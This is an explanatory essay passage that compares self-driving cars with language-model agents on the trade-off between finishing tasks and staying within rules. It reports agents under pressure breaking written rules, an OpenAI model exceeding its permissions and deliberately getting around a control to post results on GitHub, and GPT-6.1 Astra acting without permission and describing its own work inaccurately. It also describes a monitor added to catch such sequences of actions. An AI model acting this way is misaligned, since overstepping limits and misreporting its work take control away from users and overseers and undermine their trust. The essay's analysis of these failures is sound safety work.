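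When agents under pressure to persist broke a rule given in a document, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool in 98.3 per cent of cases, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. The models seem to give a user's words more weight than an organisation's written rules, even when the user has no authority to set those rules aside. But the rate of violations varied widely between models. With the rule in a document and instructions to persist, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and used instructions rather than training to make them persist.

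### Finishing the task or staying within scope

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports similar problems with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model exceeded its permissions in order to complete tasks. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only on an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark it was working on required submissions on GitHub. The model went beyond the limits of its test environment to submit its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

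OpenAI paused access to the model. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember helped. Forgetting an instruction is a fault rather than a trade-off, because a model that has lost track of a limit can't weigh it against anything. Similarly, the Cruise car's software failed to register the woman underneath it. But forgetting doesn't explain everything, because in another case the model wrote that it was deliberately getting around a control.

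Some of the model's actions looked acceptable individually but together led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Limiting the risk of each step has the same weakness in driving, because small risks add up over a trip. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious problems over the following weeks.

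Two months later, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

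Jain's explanation is plausible, and it fits the effect of persistence in *Unfinished-Bench*. But the press reports give no rates, and a comparison of two models can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. As with the highway policies, a third model might do better on both conditions. GPT-6.1 Astra also described its own work less accurately, which doesn't obviously help it finish a task. The inaccuracy may be a separate fault, or training may have rewarded reports that made the work look complete.

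### Where the comparison breaks down

Self-driving cars and language models both have hidden exchange rates and rules that get applied to unforeseen cases, but these problems are harder to measure in language models. A collision has a speed and a force, and a designer can convert a crash penalty into kilometres per crash. The harm from an answer depends on what the reader does with it and whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere. A safety score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any number of injuries, so nobody can use it to calculate how much harm the reward allows in exchange for a more helpful answer.

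The conditions are also harder to define precisely for language models. Traffic law is written in words too, and a small change in the wording of a driving rule changed which trips *ScenicRules* ranked higher. But a car maker can turn "do not cross the solid line" into positions on a map, while a principle like "assume an objective point of view", which appears in OpenAI's specification, has no such translation. Even a strict priority order wouldn't settle a conflict if people disagreed about which principle an answer broke.

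Other language models often make these judgements, and their mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and a judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe ones. It flags about 29 answers, of which about 20 are safe, so the measured rate of unsafe answers is nearly three times the true rate. The four judges in the benchmark by Li and colleagues mostly agreed, but no person checked their ratings, and judges can make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary code to check whether the agent had changed something it should have left alone. This method can detect a payment without a signature but cannot be used to decide whether an essay is objective.

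Language models can often stop more safely than cars. An agent that can't get a second signature can leave the payment unmade and report the problem, whereas a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. But this depends on the task. Lee and colleagues designed their task so that keeping the rule leaves the work only slightly incomplete, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors unable to open them.
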